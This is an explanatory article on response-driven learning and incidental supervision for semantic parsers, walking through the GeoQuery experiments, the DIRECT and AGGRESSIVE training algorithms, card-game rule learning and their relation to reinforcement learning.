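# Learning from environment feedback instead of annotated labels: response-driven learning and incidental supervision

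## Why hand-written targets are scarce and what can stand in for them

Response-driven learning trains systems that turn language into something a computer can execute, such as a database query, a robot instruction or code. The computer runs the system's output, a check compares the result with the desired one, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system accordingly, so nobody has to supply the correct query or code. *Driving Semantic Parsing from the World's Response* (Clarke, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2010) introduced the method under that name. Dan Roth, a co-author, later placed it in a larger family he called incidental supervision, in which training uses signals that exist whether or not anyone set out to label data.

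Both ideas respond to a difficulty with supervised learning, the standard method of machine learning. People collect example inputs, attach the correct output to each, and fit a statistical model to the pairs, hoping it will also handle new inputs. Almost anyone who reads email can label messages as spam or not spam to train a filter, but some other tasks require outputs that few people know how to write.

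### Semantic parsing

Semantic parsing is such a task. A semantic parser maps a sentence to a program that expresses its meaning, where "program" covers database queries and logical formulas as well as ordinary code. Clarke and colleagues illustrate it with the question "What is the largest state that borders Texas?", for which the program is

`largest(state(next_to(const(texas))))`

The program works from the inside out. The innermost part picks out Texas, `next_to` finds what borders it, `state` keeps only states, and `largest` selects the one with the greatest area. The program returns New Mexico when run on a database of US geography, and this returned value is the response.

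Researchers wrote the rules of the earliest systems by hand. LUNAR answered questions about a database of moon rocks, and SHRDLU moved toy blocks on command. Both handled fairly complex sentences, but hand-written rules became increasingly hard to extend beyond narrow domains, according to Liang (2016) in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*. In 1996, John Zelle and Raymond Mooney instead trained a parser on sentences paired with database queries. Their collection, GeoQuery, contains 880 questions about US geography, each with a hand-written query, and by Liang's account it drove nearly a decade of research. Training on inputs paired with correct programs is called full supervision.

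Liang points out that separating the program from its execution lets one understand a question without computing its answer, because the parser deals with the language and the database holds the facts. A person can also know that the answer is New Mexico without knowing how to write the query.

### Writing a program and judging an answer

To write the program for the Texas question, an annotator has to know the query language, the database's functions and the conventions behind them. For example, in one of GeoQuery's query languages, `largest` applied to states means largest by area, and *Benchmarking Meaning Representations in Neural Semantic Parsing* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2020) treats it as interchangeable with a longer expression that names the area explicitly. An annotator who took the word to mean "most populous" would need a different program, and the answer would be Louisiana.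 Even experts make mistakes. More than twenty years after GeoQuery appeared, Guo and colleagues ran its programs in several query languages, compared the results and found nearly 30 annotation errors in the Prolog versions.

A handful of such programs is not enough, because people phrase the same request in many ways. "What is the capital of Texas?" and "What is Texas' capital?" share one program, `capital(const(texas))`. Clarke and colleagues observe that parsers of their day learned rules tied to the sentence patterns in the training data, so a parser that had seen only the first pattern would fail on the second. Annotators therefore had to cover variation in the language as well as the contents of the database.

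Judging a response is easier than writing a target by hand. Clarke and colleagues write that this kind of supervision "requires no expertise", so any user can provide it. It requires no programming skill, but it can require knowledge of the subject, and someone who asks which state is the largest neighbour of Texas may well not know the answer. Still, far more people can look up an answer than can write a query, and the datasets grew as a result. Liang lists WebQuestions, with 5,810 question-answer pairs, and WikiTableQuestions, with 22,033 questions about tables from Wikipedia, neither of which required anyone to write a program. A noticeable fraction of the answers in WebQuestions are imperfect because each had to come from a single page of Freebase, a large public database of facts.

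Full supervision also involves repeated work, because each program is written for one query language and one database, and a new interface may need a new set of programs. Guo and colleagues show a single request, for flights from Pittsburgh to Atlanta tomorrow morning, in four query languages. Three versions contain a predicate for "tomorrow", but the fourth, in the common database language SQL, needs an actual date, 20 January 1991, which is not in the sentence. GeoQuery's programs were first written in Prolog, and different groups of researchers later produced versions in SQL, in a functional query language and in lambda calculus, the last by manual conversion.

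The answer, New Mexico, is the same in all four. A set of questions and answers can therefore be reused with a different query language, provided that an engine exists to execute the new programs. Guo and colleagues combined three datasets with four languages and found that six of the twelve combinations had no execution engine, so they had to build the missing ones.

### Roth's argument against relying on annotation

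Kamath and Das (2018), in *A Survey on Semantic Parsing*, conclude that the need for complex annotation made fully supervised parsers hard to scale and kept them in narrow domains. Roth (2017), in *Incidental Supervision*, argues more generally that we will "never have enough annotated data to train all the models we need" by collecting labels task by task. Crowdsourcing, in which many untrained workers each label a little, helps with relatively small tasks. Roth considers it unrealistic when one instance takes an expert five minutes to label, which he says is common for semantic parsing and for marking relations between events in text.

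Roth cites no measurement for the five-minute figure, so it is best read as an experienced researcher's estimate. At that rate, GeoQuery's 880 programs would take about 73 hours, and the 5,418 questions in ATIS, the flight-booking dataset behind the Pittsburgh example, would take about 450 hours. A funded project can pay for either. The argument depends much more on the number of tasks than on the cost of any one, since each new database, agent or representation can require new annotations.

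Money cannot always solve the shortage of annotations. Roth writes that annotation is sometimes impossible, especially when the intermediate representation is ill-defined but the outcome that builds on it is clear. For example, two experts might disagree about how to represent "borders" in a question and still agree that the answer is New Mexico.

Kamath and Das describe a 2015 method by Wang and colleagues in which a grammar first generates programs with stilted English versions of them, and crowd workers then rephrase the English. This gives every example a full program without an expert having to write each one. The method produced 12,602 examples in eight small domains, and Kamath and Das add that paraphrasing takes workers less effort than finding answers. An expert still has to prepare a starting vocabulary for each database, so the method reduces the work of adding a new domain but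 doesn't eliminate it.

Large pretrained language models learn from raw text by predicting hidden or upcoming words. *Indirectly Supervised Natural Language Processing* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a tutorial that Roth helped to teach, argues that those that generate text still depend on supervision, since they go on to use "vast amounts of supervision and reinforcement learning signals". The tutorial's slides (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describe the human feedback that went into these models as more costly than earlier forms of supervision.

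### Incidental supervision

Roth's alternative is to use incidental signals, which he defines as weak signals that exist in the data and the environment independently of the task and correlate with its correct outputs. One signal is rarely sufficient, so a learning algorithm usually has to combine several. According to the 2023 slides, nobody annotates for these signals or assumes that they are exhaustive, and they are used when present.

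Roth describes three forms of incidental supervision. In the simplest, the cues are in existing data. For example, when a name becomes frequent in English and Russian news during the same weeks, the shared timing helps match its two spellings.

Another form of incidental supervision applies to tasks whose output has many interdependent parts, such as identifying who did what to whom, when and where in a sentence. There are no large collections of text with all these relations marked together, but separate collections cover verbs, prepositions or expressions of time. Roth proposes training a simple model on each collection, then choosing the combination of their outputs that satisfies known constraints on how the parts fit together. This avoids the need for joint annotation, but each simple model still needs its own labels.

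The remaining form is feedback on the system's behaviour, which response-driven learning uses. This feedback is about the action that results from executing the program, which Roth calls a "simple derivative" of the program. Roth considers it technically harder to exploit than the other forms, but bound to be available because people build these systems to use them.

Such feedback fits his definition somewhat loosely. Old newspapers exist independently of any transliteration task, but a verdict on "New Mexico" exists only because someone asked the question and a person or machine judged the reply. The feedback in the 2010 experiments was even less incidental, because Clarke and colleagues obtained the correct answers by executing GeoQuery's hand-written programs, which they then withheld from the learner. That design fairly tests whether a parser can learn without seeing programs, but it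 does not show that the method saved anyone the work of writing them.

Incidental supervision is easy to confuse with distant supervision, which Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) developed for extracting facts from text in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*. They took 1.8 million facts from Freebase, covering 102 relations such as a film's director or a person's place of birth, and searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both entities in a fact. They used each sentence as a training example for the relation. These labels are noisy, so they pooled the evidence from many sentences about the same pair. For example, a sentence that calls *Saving Private Ryan* "Steven Spielberg's film" could mean that he wrote or produced it rather than directed it. Their system extracted 10,000 facts with a precision of 67.6%.

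Roth distinguishes distant from incidental supervision by what the learner receives. In distant supervision, the learner gets a complete training set, labeled by a heuristic instead of an annotator, and ordinary supervised learning follows. Under incidental supervision, a complete training set never exists. For the Texas question, distant supervision would need a rule that pairs the question with a program, perhaps a wrong one, before training starts. In response-driven learning, the parser receives only the question and has to propose a program itself. The distinction is a little less clear in practice, since one of the 2010 algorithms saves the programs that pass the check and retrains on them, but those programs are the parser's own output and at first cover only a few of the questions.

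### The ladder of supervision

One can rank the options by how much each gives away about the correct program.

| Supervision | What the learner gets for the Texas question | What someone has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | `largest(state(next_to(const(texas))))` | A query written by an expert |
| Expected answer | New Mexico | The answer, from a person or a reference work |
| Right-or-wrong verdict | "Right" or "wrong" for the response to a program it proposed | A judgement on that response |
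| No signal | The question alone | Nothing further |

Kamath and Das, like much of the field, call training on answers weak supervision. How much an expected answer differs from a verdict of right or wrong depends on who does the checking. Once an expected answer such as New Mexico is stored, a computer can test thousands of candidate programs for the same question with almost no effort. A human judge has to check each response individually, and a verdict of "wrong" doesn't reveal the right answer. Clarke and colleagues used a setup between these two, in which an automatic check compared responses with stored answers but gave the learner only +1 or −1.

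Goldwasser, Reichart and colleagues (2011) compared three of these levels of supervision on GeoQuery in *Confidence Driven Unsupervised Semantic Parsing*. A parser trained on 250 full programs reached 80.4% accuracy, and one trained on verdicts for 250 questions reached 73.2%. A parser with no outside signal reached 66.4% by training on its own outputs. It kept those that followed patterns it had produced repeatedly, on the theory that a recurring pattern is more likely to be correct. The same model with hand-set starting weights and no training scored 22.2%.

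Most of the improvement over the untrained model thus came without any verdict or program, which may be due as much to GeoQuery as to the method. The domain is small, and the parser started with a hand-made list linking words to database symbols, a general dictionary of related words, and rules that excluded ill-formed programs. The learning algorithm mattered too. With a simpler one, the parser reached 69.2% with verdicts and only 53.6% with no signal.

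Each weaker form of supervision moves work from the annotator to the learner. Given only the answer "New Mexico", the learner has to treat the correct program as a hidden (latent) variable and search for it among a very large number of candidates. Some of these return the expected answer by accident. New Mexico is also the largest state that borders Colorado, so a program that names Colorado instead of the correct state would pass the check. The value of response-driven learning therefore depends on how the learner can use a verdict on the result to learn a program it has never been shown, and on how much accuracy is lost compared with full supervision.

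## The response-driven training loop

The parser in the 2010 experiments performs poorly at first. In each round, it proposes one program for every training question, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parser using the mark of +1 or −1 that each response receives. Clarke and colleagues repeat this until a round produces nothing new.

### Predicting a program and checking the response

For each question, the parser chooses a program and an alignment, which records which words account for which symbols. In the Texas question, the right alignment pairs "largest" with `largest`, "state" with `state`, "borders" with `next_to` and "Texas" with `const(texas)`. Nobody marks these pairs in the training data, so the alignment is hidden, just as the program is. The parser needs the alignment to apply what it learns about a word in one question to other questions.

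Clarke and colleagues define the parser as a function that returns the highest-scoring combination:

`F_w(x) = arg max over (y, z) of w · Φ(x, y, z)`

Here x is the question, y is an alignment and z is a program. Φ turns these into a list of numbers called features, such as how closely the word "borders" resembles the words listed for `next_to`. The score is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight in the vector w, and training changes only w.

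With r as the stored answer, the check is:

`Feedback(x, z) = +1 if execute(z) = r, and −1 otherwise`

The check does not examine the contents of the hidden program z. Roth therefore stresses that z must be executable, since otherwise the environment has nothing to respond to.

The learner receives a single feedback value for the whole program. The Texas program involves four choices of symbol and three choices about how to nest them, and a −1 doesn't show which of the seven were wrong. *Learning From Natural Instructions* (Goldwasser and Roth, 2014) calls this the fault assignment problem. It hardly arises under full supervision, because comparing the learner's program with the correct one exposes each wrong choice.

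### DIRECT and AGGRESSIVE

Clarke and colleagues offer two algorithms for learning from the marks. For each question, both run only the top-scoring program, whereas policy gradient methods sample programs. The two algorithms differ in what they store and how they retrain.

DIRECT learns by classifying attempts as good or bad. After each verdict, it divides the attempt's features by the number of words in the question, so that long questions do not count for more than short ones, and stores them with a label of +1 or −1. At the end of each round, it trains a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the widest gap between two classes, on all the attempts so far. The classifier's weights become the parser's new w. Training stops when a round adds no new attempts to the store.

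AGGRESSIVE trains only on programs that pass the check. It stores each one with its question and alignment, replacing any earlier success for that question, and treats the stored programs as though an expert had written them. A structural support vector machine is trained to score the stored program above every other program for the same question, with a wider margin over programs that differ from it in more of their choices. Training stops when a round leaves the store unchanged.

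The margin matters because each stored program was already the parser's top choice. A learner that adjusts its weights only after a mistake would not update on these programs, and Clarke and colleagues warn in a footnote that such learners may not generalize under this scheme. Requiring the stored program to outscore the alternatives by a margin lets the weights change even when the ranking is already correct.

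A made-up run with two questions shows the difference. Suppose the training set also contains "What is the largest state?", with the program `largest(state(all))` and the answer Alaska, and the starting weights happen to get it right. For the Texas question they produce

`state(next_to(largest(const(texas))))`

All four symbols are correct, but the nesting is wrong. `largest` is applied to Texas alone, so the program returns all the neighbours of Texas (Arkansas, Louisiana, New Mexico and Oklahoma) and the check gives −1.

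In round one, DIRECT stores the Alaska program as a success and the Texas program as a failure. Retraining raises the weight for putting `largest` around `state` and lowers the weight for putting it around a constant. Both changes are correct. Retraining may also lower the weight for pairing "borders" with `next_to`, a correct choice that was part of the failed program. If the nesting weights have changed enough by round two, the parser proposes the correct program, which returns New Mexico and earns +1. DIRECT stores this success and keeps the old failure. Since both programs pair "borders" with `next_to`, retraining can now link the difference in feedback to the nesting.

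AGGRESSIVE stores only the Alaska program in round one, and the Texas question contributes nothing. Retraining strengthens `largest` around `state`, because the Alaska program has to beat its rivals by a margin, but it does not penalize the pairing of "borders" with `next_to`. If the parser then gets the Texas question right in round two, AGGRESSIVE stores that program too. The program must then outscore all its competitors, including the failed attempt and many programs that nobody has run. A single +1 therefore counts as evidence against every other program for that question, which is why the algorithm is called AGGRESSIVE. A wrong program that passed the check by luck would also lower the right program's score.

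DIRECT has a different weakness. The parser ranks programs for one question at a time, but the classifier is trained to separate successful attempts from failed ones across all questions. If most early attempts containing `traverse` (the symbol for a river running through a state) fail, the classifier can reduce its errors by penalizing `traverse` everywhere, including in questions that need it.

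Neither algorithm depends on support vector machines. Clarke and colleagues allow other learners in the retraining step, and Roth later pointed out that the same scheme could train parsers built from neural networks.

### Building only well-typed programs

Most parsers of the time extracted rules from annotated programs. This parser has no annotated programs to learn from, so it considers everything the query language permits. Clarke and colleagues cut the candidates to about 13 symbols per word on average, but at that rate the four content words of the Texas question still allow more than 28,000 combinations of symbols, before any decision about nesting.

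They search this space with an integer linear program, an optimization problem in which the unknowns are whole numbers and both the score and the constraints are simple sums. Here, each unknown is either 0 or 1. Some unknowns determine whether a word is paired with a symbol, and others determine whether one symbol is the argument of another. Each unknown set to 1 adds its own score, computed from the features and weights, and a solver looks for the combination that satisfies the constraints and has the highest total score.

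The solver must also respect the constraints. Each word or phrase goes with exactly one symbol. Nesting runs in one direction and cannot form a loop. A nesting switch can be on only if both of its symbols are in use, the outer one is a function, and their types agree. For example, the function for length accepts only rivers, so the parser cannot produce a query for the length of Texas, even if the words seem to match well.

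The Texas question shows how much this helps. Its four symbols can be chained in 24 orders, but `const(texas)` takes no argument and has to come innermost, which leaves six. Under the definitions in UT Austin's *Geoquery*, a guide to the query language, three of these six return New Mexico and the other three list all the neighbours. So a parser that has the right symbols and picks a legal order at random has a 50% chance of passing.

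Such constraints are useful under any kind of supervision, but the parser depends on them when the signal is weak. An annotated program shows the learner how to treat each word, even if the parser's own attempt was nonsense. A −1 for a nonsensical program carries almost no information, and AGGRESSIVE does not use it. If nearly all proposals were nonsense, the loop would have almost no successes to learn from.

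However, the search requires a lot of computation because integer linear programs are hard to solve in general. Clarke and colleagues say they trained on only 250 questions because of scalability.

### The GeoQuery experiment

Clarke and colleagues drew 250 GeoQuery questions at random for training and another 250 for testing. They measured execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the parser's program returns the expected response. For an upper bound, they trained the same model on the 250 hand-written programs.

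| Training method | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting weights only) | 22.2% | not reported |
| DIRECT | 75.2% | 69.2% |
| AGGRESSIVE | 82.4% | 73.2% |
| Full supervision | 87.6% | 80.4% |

With its starting weights, the model answered about 55 of the training questions correctly. AGGRESSIVE therefore had about 55 programs to train on in its first round, while DIRECT had those plus nearly 200 failures. DIRECT's accuracy on the training questions fell after that round, then recovered. Clarke and colleagues suspect the excess of failures caused the drop. AGGRESSIVE learned faster and ended up covering more of the training questions.

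AGGRESSIVE and DIRECT both answered the same 66.8% of the training questions correctly. AGGRESSIVE alone answered another 16%, and DIRECT alone answered 8.8%. Failures apparently contain information that AGGRESSIVE misses, and the paper suggests combining the two methods.

On the test questions, AGGRESSIVE answers 18 fewer correctly than full supervision and 10 more than DIRECT. These results come from a single random split, and with 250 test questions, chance can move a score by about five percentage points in either direction. Both algorithms improve so much on the starting point that there is little doubt the loop works, but the evidence that AGGRESSIVE is better than DIRECT is weaker.

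Clarke and colleagues also describe their results as competitive with earlier, fully supervised parsers. Wong and Mooney's had reached about 75% with some 310 annotated programs and 86.6% with 800, and Zettlemoyer and Collins's had reached 79.3% and later 86.1% with 600. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is loose because the groups split GeoQuery into training and test questions differently. A parser may score higher simply because its test questions were easier or more of its training examples resembled them.

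The groups may also have measured accuracy differently. According to *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics* (Liang, Jordan and Klein, 2011), researchers usually scored semantic parsers on whether the program was correct, which is stricter than scoring whether it returns the right answer. The difference seems to be small on GeoQuery, where one fully supervised parser got 88.2% of the programs and 88.9% of the answers right.

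### Help besides the verdicts

The parser had considerable help beyond binary feedback. It started with a small handmade lexicon that listed an average of 1.42 words for each function and 1.07 for each constant. For example, the lexicon listed "borders", "next" and "adjacent" under `next_to`, so the parser did not have to learn from feedback what "borders" means.

For words outside the lexicon, the parser used WordNet, a large database of synonyms and other relations between English words. To help decide which symbols to nest, it used a dependency parser, a separate program that finds the grammatical links between words. Words close together in the grammatical structure are more likely to belong to symbols that combine directly. Dependency parsers generally learn from sentences that linguists have annotated by hand, so the parser still relied indirectly on annotation, though for another task.

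Clarke and colleagues also set the starting weights for three features and a constant term by hand. They chose the values by trying them on the training questions and looking at the feedback, so people had already learned something from the verdicts before the algorithm started. Without a reasonable starting point, AGGRESSIVE's store could have been empty after the first round.

The feedback was unusually reliable because it came from GeoQuery's own programs rather than from real users, who might get bored, misread the question or not know the answer.

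The 2010 paper does not remove each kind of help one at a time, so it is hard to say exactly how much each contributed. A later experiment by Goldwasser and colleagues gives some idea. Their parser, which received no verdicts, reached 66.4% by training on its most confident outputs. They also trained it on all of its outputs, right or wrong, and kept the version whose outputs looked most consistent overall, which scored 65.6%. With the same kind of lexicon, constraints and starting weights, removing the check altogether therefore lowered the score by about eight points compared with AGGRESSIVE.

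Liang, Jordan and Klein say the loop needs help because a question contributes a success only if the single top-scoring program returns the right answer, so the model must be "non-trivially good" before learning starts. Their own parser keeps up to 100 candidate programs for each question and learns from the question if at least one returns the right answer. With all weights at zero, about 30% of their training questions met this condition, and the share rose to about 97% within a few rounds.

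On the same 250 training and 250 test questions, their parser reached 84.0%, compared with 73.2% for AGGRESSIVE and 80.4% for the fully supervised version of the 2010 parser. It used about 0.5 lexicon words per function and no WordNet. With one extra hand-picked word for each domain-specific symbol, it reached 87.6%. The two systems represent programs differently, so the comparison does not show that the wider search caused the whole improvement. Still, the result suggests that the 2010 loop made poor use of its answers. The wider search needs stored answers and would be impractical with a human judge.

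### Learning card-game rules from instructions

A database question has one answer, but a program can also be a rule that applies to many situations. Goldwasser and Roth (2011), in a conference paper also called *Learning from Natural Instructions*, used the loop to teach a computer which moves are legal in FreeCell, a solitaire card game. The input is an instruction such as "You can move any of the top cards to an empty freecell", where a free cell is a space that holds one card. The program is a logical rule:

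`move(a1, a2) ← top(a1, x1) ∧ card(a1) ∧ freecell(a2) ∧ empty(a2)`

Moving a1 to a2 is legal if a1 is a card on top of a pile and a2 is an empty free cell. To check a proposed rule, the computer applies it to ten legal and ten illegal moves and compares the results with the moves' labels. This set was deliberately small, so that the learner could not work out the rule from the moves alone and had to get it from the text. Training followed DIRECT.

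The solver again rules out some malformed programs, here by requiring every condition in a rule to connect, directly or through other conditions, to the card being moved or its destination. Without this constraint, a rule could require that some free cell be empty without specifying that the card is moving to that cell. Such a condition would be true in most positions early in a game and could agree with many of the labelled moves.

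The experiment covered moves to a free cell, to a home cell (where the player builds up the finished suits) and to the tableau (the main columns of cards), with 25 differently worded instructions for each kind of move. Goldwasser and Roth tested the resulting rules on 900 other moves, half of them legal, so guessing would score 50%. Training raised accuracy from 78% to 95.6% for free cell moves, from 53.2% to 67.2% for home cell moves, and from 53.6% to 62.8% for tableau moves. The trained parser scored about the same on instructions with new wording, at 96.7%, 66.8% and 60.8%.

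Accuracy is lower for the move with the longer rule. The free-cell rule has four conditions, while the tableau rule has ten because it must compare both the colours and the values of two cards. Any missing or misplaced condition can make the rule wrong. The abstract's claim that the system can eventually "play the game legally" is generous for tableau moves, where the system does only 13 points better than guessing.

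The 2014 article addresses the fault assignment problem with a new algorithm that learns from both kinds of verdict. It leaves the weights alone after a success and stores the successful program. After a failure, it looks for an earlier success on the same input. If there is one, the algorithm moves the weights toward the stored program and away from the failed one:

`w ← w + Φ(stored program) − Φ(failed program)`

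Any choice that the failed program shares with the earlier successful one cancels out, so the update penalizes only the failed program's other choices. If there is no earlier success, the algorithm subtracts the features of the failed program, which penalizes all its choices equally. Failures could easily dominate training, so the algorithm limits the number of these cruder updates to the number of successes.

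When a program fails, a refined version of the algorithm penalizes some of the parser's choices less than others. It keeps statistics on the choices made in successful programs and reduces the penalty for those that usually go with the same words. Goldwasser and Roth give the example of a question about the largest city in New York, where the parser wrongly reads "New York" as the city instead of the state. "Largest" nearly always goes with the same symbol in successful programs, so that choice keeps most of its weight. "New York" is sometimes a city and sometimes a state, so the choice of city gets a heavier penalty and the parser is more likely to try the state next time. The method can also give a correct choice a heavier penalty because it is rare.

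On the GeoQuery questions from 2010, the new algorithm scored 79.6%, and 81.6% with the refinement, compared with 73.2% for AGGRESSIVE. Part of the gain may come from the 2014 parser also adding words to its lexicon whenever a program succeeded. The 2014 parser answered three more of the 250 questions correctly than the fully supervised 2010 model, a difference well within chance. Goldwasser and Roth also report beating Liang, Jordan and Klein's parser, but they give its score as 78.9%, while Liang, Jordan and Klein measured 84.0% on this split.

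The article extends the card-game experiment to ten rules from several solitaire games, with ten instructions for each. The check uses fewer moves than before, five legal and five illegal per rule, and a candidate rule passes only if it classifies all ten correctly. Random guessing would pass only about once in a thousand attempts, but a faulty rule can still pass if the ten moves include none that it misclassifies. Average accuracy on new moves across the ten rules rose from about 64% before training to 79% after it. Individual results ranged from 64.1% for FreeCell's tableau rule to 94.8% for its free-cell rule.

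Goldwasser and Roth then trained the parser on nine rules and gave it instructions for the tenth, but no labelled moves. Average accuracy fell only to about 78%. This is good evidence that the parser had learned something about the language of card games, since it had no labelled moves for the tenth rule to fit. Accuracy on the simplest rules did not fall. One rule from the game Accordion depends on a symbol that none of the other nine use, and accuracy on that rule fell from 72.4% to 67.8%.

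## How learning from responses relates to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to increase its expected future reward. Roth calls response-driven learning "conceptually related, but technically different" from reinforcement learning. The 2010 parser seems to fit the description above, with a database as its environment and +1 or −1 as its reward. Roth explains the difference only by saying that the goal is to learn a complex structured model, such as a semantic parser, which is latent and has to be executable.

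That explanation does not distinguish response-driven learning from reinforcement learning, because a semantic parser can also learn by standard reinforcement learning. Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) trained one that way in *From Language to Programs*. Its programs were latent and executable, like those of 2010, so any technical difference must lie in the algorithms.

### Choosing what to try

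In both reinforcement learning and response-driven learning, the learner finds out only at the end whether an attempt worked. A system learning chess may lose after forty moves without being told which move was bad, and the 2010 parser gets a −1 that doesn't show which symbol was wrong.

The algorithms differ in how they choose what to try. A reinforcement learning system usually samples its actions from a policy, which assigns a probability to every available action, so it sometimes tries one that currently looks second best. The parser of Clarke and colleagues always runs its top-scoring program. If that program fails on the Texas question, the parser will run it again in the next round unless retraining has changed the weights.

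The environments also differ. In a typical reinforcement learning problem, each action changes the situation in which the system chooses the next one. GeoQuery's database never changes, and it responds only once, to a finished program. But this difference depends partly on how the problem is described. Guu and colleagues treat writing a program as a series of decisions, one symbol at a time, with a reward after the last, so the unfinished program is the situation that changes with each action.

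The 2010 loop stores attempts and retrains an ordinary supervised learner on them. A basic policy gradient method instead adjusts the weights slightly after each sampled attempt, then discards the attempt.

Clarke and colleagues drew a different distinction, based on the kind of text involved. They noted that earlier work on learning from an external world used text that refers directly to the state of that world, such as an instruction about a button on the screen. Their own work used questions that request information without referring to such a state. But they added that their framework could also handle the first kind of text, so the distinction is more about the task than about how the system learns.

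### Stored answers and live verdicts

A learner can test far more programs against a stored answer than a user could judge. But the system can also store and reuse a user's judgments, because a database always returns the same response to the same program. Once a user has accepted "New Mexico" as the answer to a question, the system can check every later candidate for that question automatically, just as it would with a stored answer. A rejection is less informative, but it still rules out every program that returns the rejected response. If the user has rejected the full list of Texas's neighbours, the system need not ask about another program that returns the same list. Until the user accepts a response, the learner has to find a correct one in few attempts, at the stage when it knows least.

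### The program as a latent variable

Liang, Jordan and Klein took full advantage of stored answers. Where the 2010 parser only ranks programs, theirs gives each one a probability, using the same kind of weighted features:

`p_w(z | x) ∝ exp(w · Φ(x, z))`

Here x is the question, z is a program and w is the weight vector, as before. The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are proportional to the expression on the right and add up to 1.

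Since the program is latent, training maximizes the marginal likelihood of the stored answer, which is the total probability of all programs that return it. If three programs with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 return New Mexico and no others do, the marginal likelihood of New Mexico is 0.35. Raising any of the three raises the total, and training doesn't require identifying which is correct. A small penalty on large weights discourages overfitting.

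This total is hard to compute. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with the length of the question. The parser can efficiently add up the probabilities of all programs, because each program's score is a sum over small parts that many programs share. But whether a program returns New Mexico depends on the whole program, so the parser cannot use the same shortcut to add up only the correct ones.

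Liang, Jordan and Klein approximate the total with beam search. The parser builds programs for short stretches of the question, combines them into programs for longer stretches, and keeps only the 100 best candidates for each stretch. The computer runs the remaining complete programs. A standard numerical optimizer, L-BFGS, then adjusts the weights to move probability toward the candidates that returned the right answer. The parser searches again with the new weights, and the two steps alternate five times.

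With the 600 training questions in their main experiment and 100 candidates per question, this procedure can require up to 60,000 checks per round, or 300,000 over five rounds. The 2010 loop needed 250 checks per round.

The parser answered 88.6% of the 280 GeoQuery test questions correctly, and 91.1% with a few extra hand-picked words in its lexicon. The best earlier parser, by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, reached 88.9% using annotated programs. That is about one question more than the first score and about six fewer than the second, so the safe conclusion is that training on answers had caught up with training on programs in this small domain.

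The other test was Jobs, a set of questions about job listings, with 500 for training and 140 for testing. The parser scored 91.4%, or 95.0% with the extra words, compared with 79.3% for Zettlemoyer and Collins's fully supervised parser on the same split. This comparison somewhat favors the newer parser, because it was scored on correct answers and the older one on correct programs. The answers also came from an artificial database, which Liang, Jordan and Klein filled with 100 random jobs. They did this because nearly half the questions returned nothing from the real database, and an empty response is a poor check when many wrong programs return nothing too.

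The same paper also helps explain a discrepancy in the GeoQuery results for 250 training questions. The 78.9% that Goldwasser and Roth quote for this parser is an average over ten random splits, while the 84.0% is for the single 2010 split, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

On the surface, this method looks unlike reinforcement learning. Its terms come from statistics, and it has no policy, sampling or reward.

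### Following instructions by policy gradient

Two years earlier, *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions* (Branavan, Chen and colleagues, 2009) had taken the opposite approach to a similar problem. Its system read Microsoft help articles and carried out the steps in Windows 2000 by clicking and typing. Each article contained about ten actions, and the system chose each one from about 27 options.

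In this task, unlike in GeoQuery, actions change the environment. A click can open a menu, and the system must then choose its next action from what is on the screen. It doesn't know what a click will do until it tries. Running 100 candidates per article would mean restarting Windows in the same state 100 times. Branavan and colleagues ran Windows in a virtual machine, which let them save and restore its state quickly, but they still designed their method to get as much as possible from each attempt.

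Their policy has the same exponential form as Liang, Jordan and Klein's model, but it assigns probabilities to single actions. For each article, the system samples a whole sequence of actions, carries it out and receives a reward. It then takes a step in the direction that makes the sampled actions more likely, with the change in the weights multiplied by the reward, so a large positive reward makes the sequence much more likely and a negative reward makes it less likely.

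The natural reward would be whether the system had solved the computer problem, but that was hard to verify automatically. Branavan and colleagues instead checked whether the system could continue to the next sentence, which required no stored answer for any article. If the next instruction mentions "Run" and the screen shows a Run option, the earlier steps were probably right. If no word in the sentence matches anything on the screen, an earlier step must have gone wrong, and the reward is −1. Otherwise the reward is positive, rising with the share of words the system has used and falling with the number of actions to discourage pointless clicking.

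| Training signal | Correct actions, Windows | Completed articles, Windows | Correct actions, puzzle | Completed tutorials, puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 64.7% | 37.5% | 42.8% | 45.3% |
| Reward plus some annotated examples | 72.3% | 47.5% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| Full supervision | 75.6% | 52.5% | 63.2% | 63.0% |

The system was trained on 70 Windows articles and tested on 40 others. A simple baseline that left-clicked on whatever each sentence named got 28.7% of the actions right. With the reward alone, the system's action accuracy was within 11 percentage points of full supervision, and annotating 20 of the 70 training articles closed most of that gap.

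The puzzle columns are for Crossblock, a game in which players clear a grid by drawing lines, and for which people had written tutorials. Here the reward did depend on whether the system had solved the puzzle, yet the gap to full supervision was larger, about 20 points on actions. The small number of training tutorials (40) may be one reason. Another is that a system can solve a puzzle without understanding the tutorial. When Branavan and colleagues hid the text, the system still solved 34% of the puzzles. A GeoQuery answer is harder to get without understanding the question, because the database alone does not reveal what was asked.

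### Expected reward and marginal likelihood

Guu and colleagues showed that the statistical method and the reinforcement learning method maximize closely related quantities. Let R(z) be 1 if program z returns the stored answer and 0 if it does not. The expected reward on one question is each program's reward multiplied by its probability, added up over all programs:

`expected reward = Σ_z R(z) · p_w(z | x)`

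Wrong programs add nothing to this sum, so for a single question it equals the marginal likelihood, which is the total probability of the programs that return the right answer. This is also the chance that a program sampled from the parser will pass the check, and p denotes this success rate.

They part ways once there are several questions. Reinforcement learning adds up the success rates, while the likelihood of the whole training set multiplies them:

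`expected reward = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ`

`likelihood = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ`

Suppose one parser has success rates of 0.9 and 0.01 on two questions, and another has 0.45 on both. Expected reward depends on the sum of the rates, which is 0.91 for the first parser and 0.90 for the second, so the first is slightly better. Likelihood is the product of the rates, which is 0.009 for the first and about 0.2 for the second, so by this measure the second is far better. Under likelihood, a parser cannot make up for failing one question by doing well on another, because one small factor makes the whole product small.

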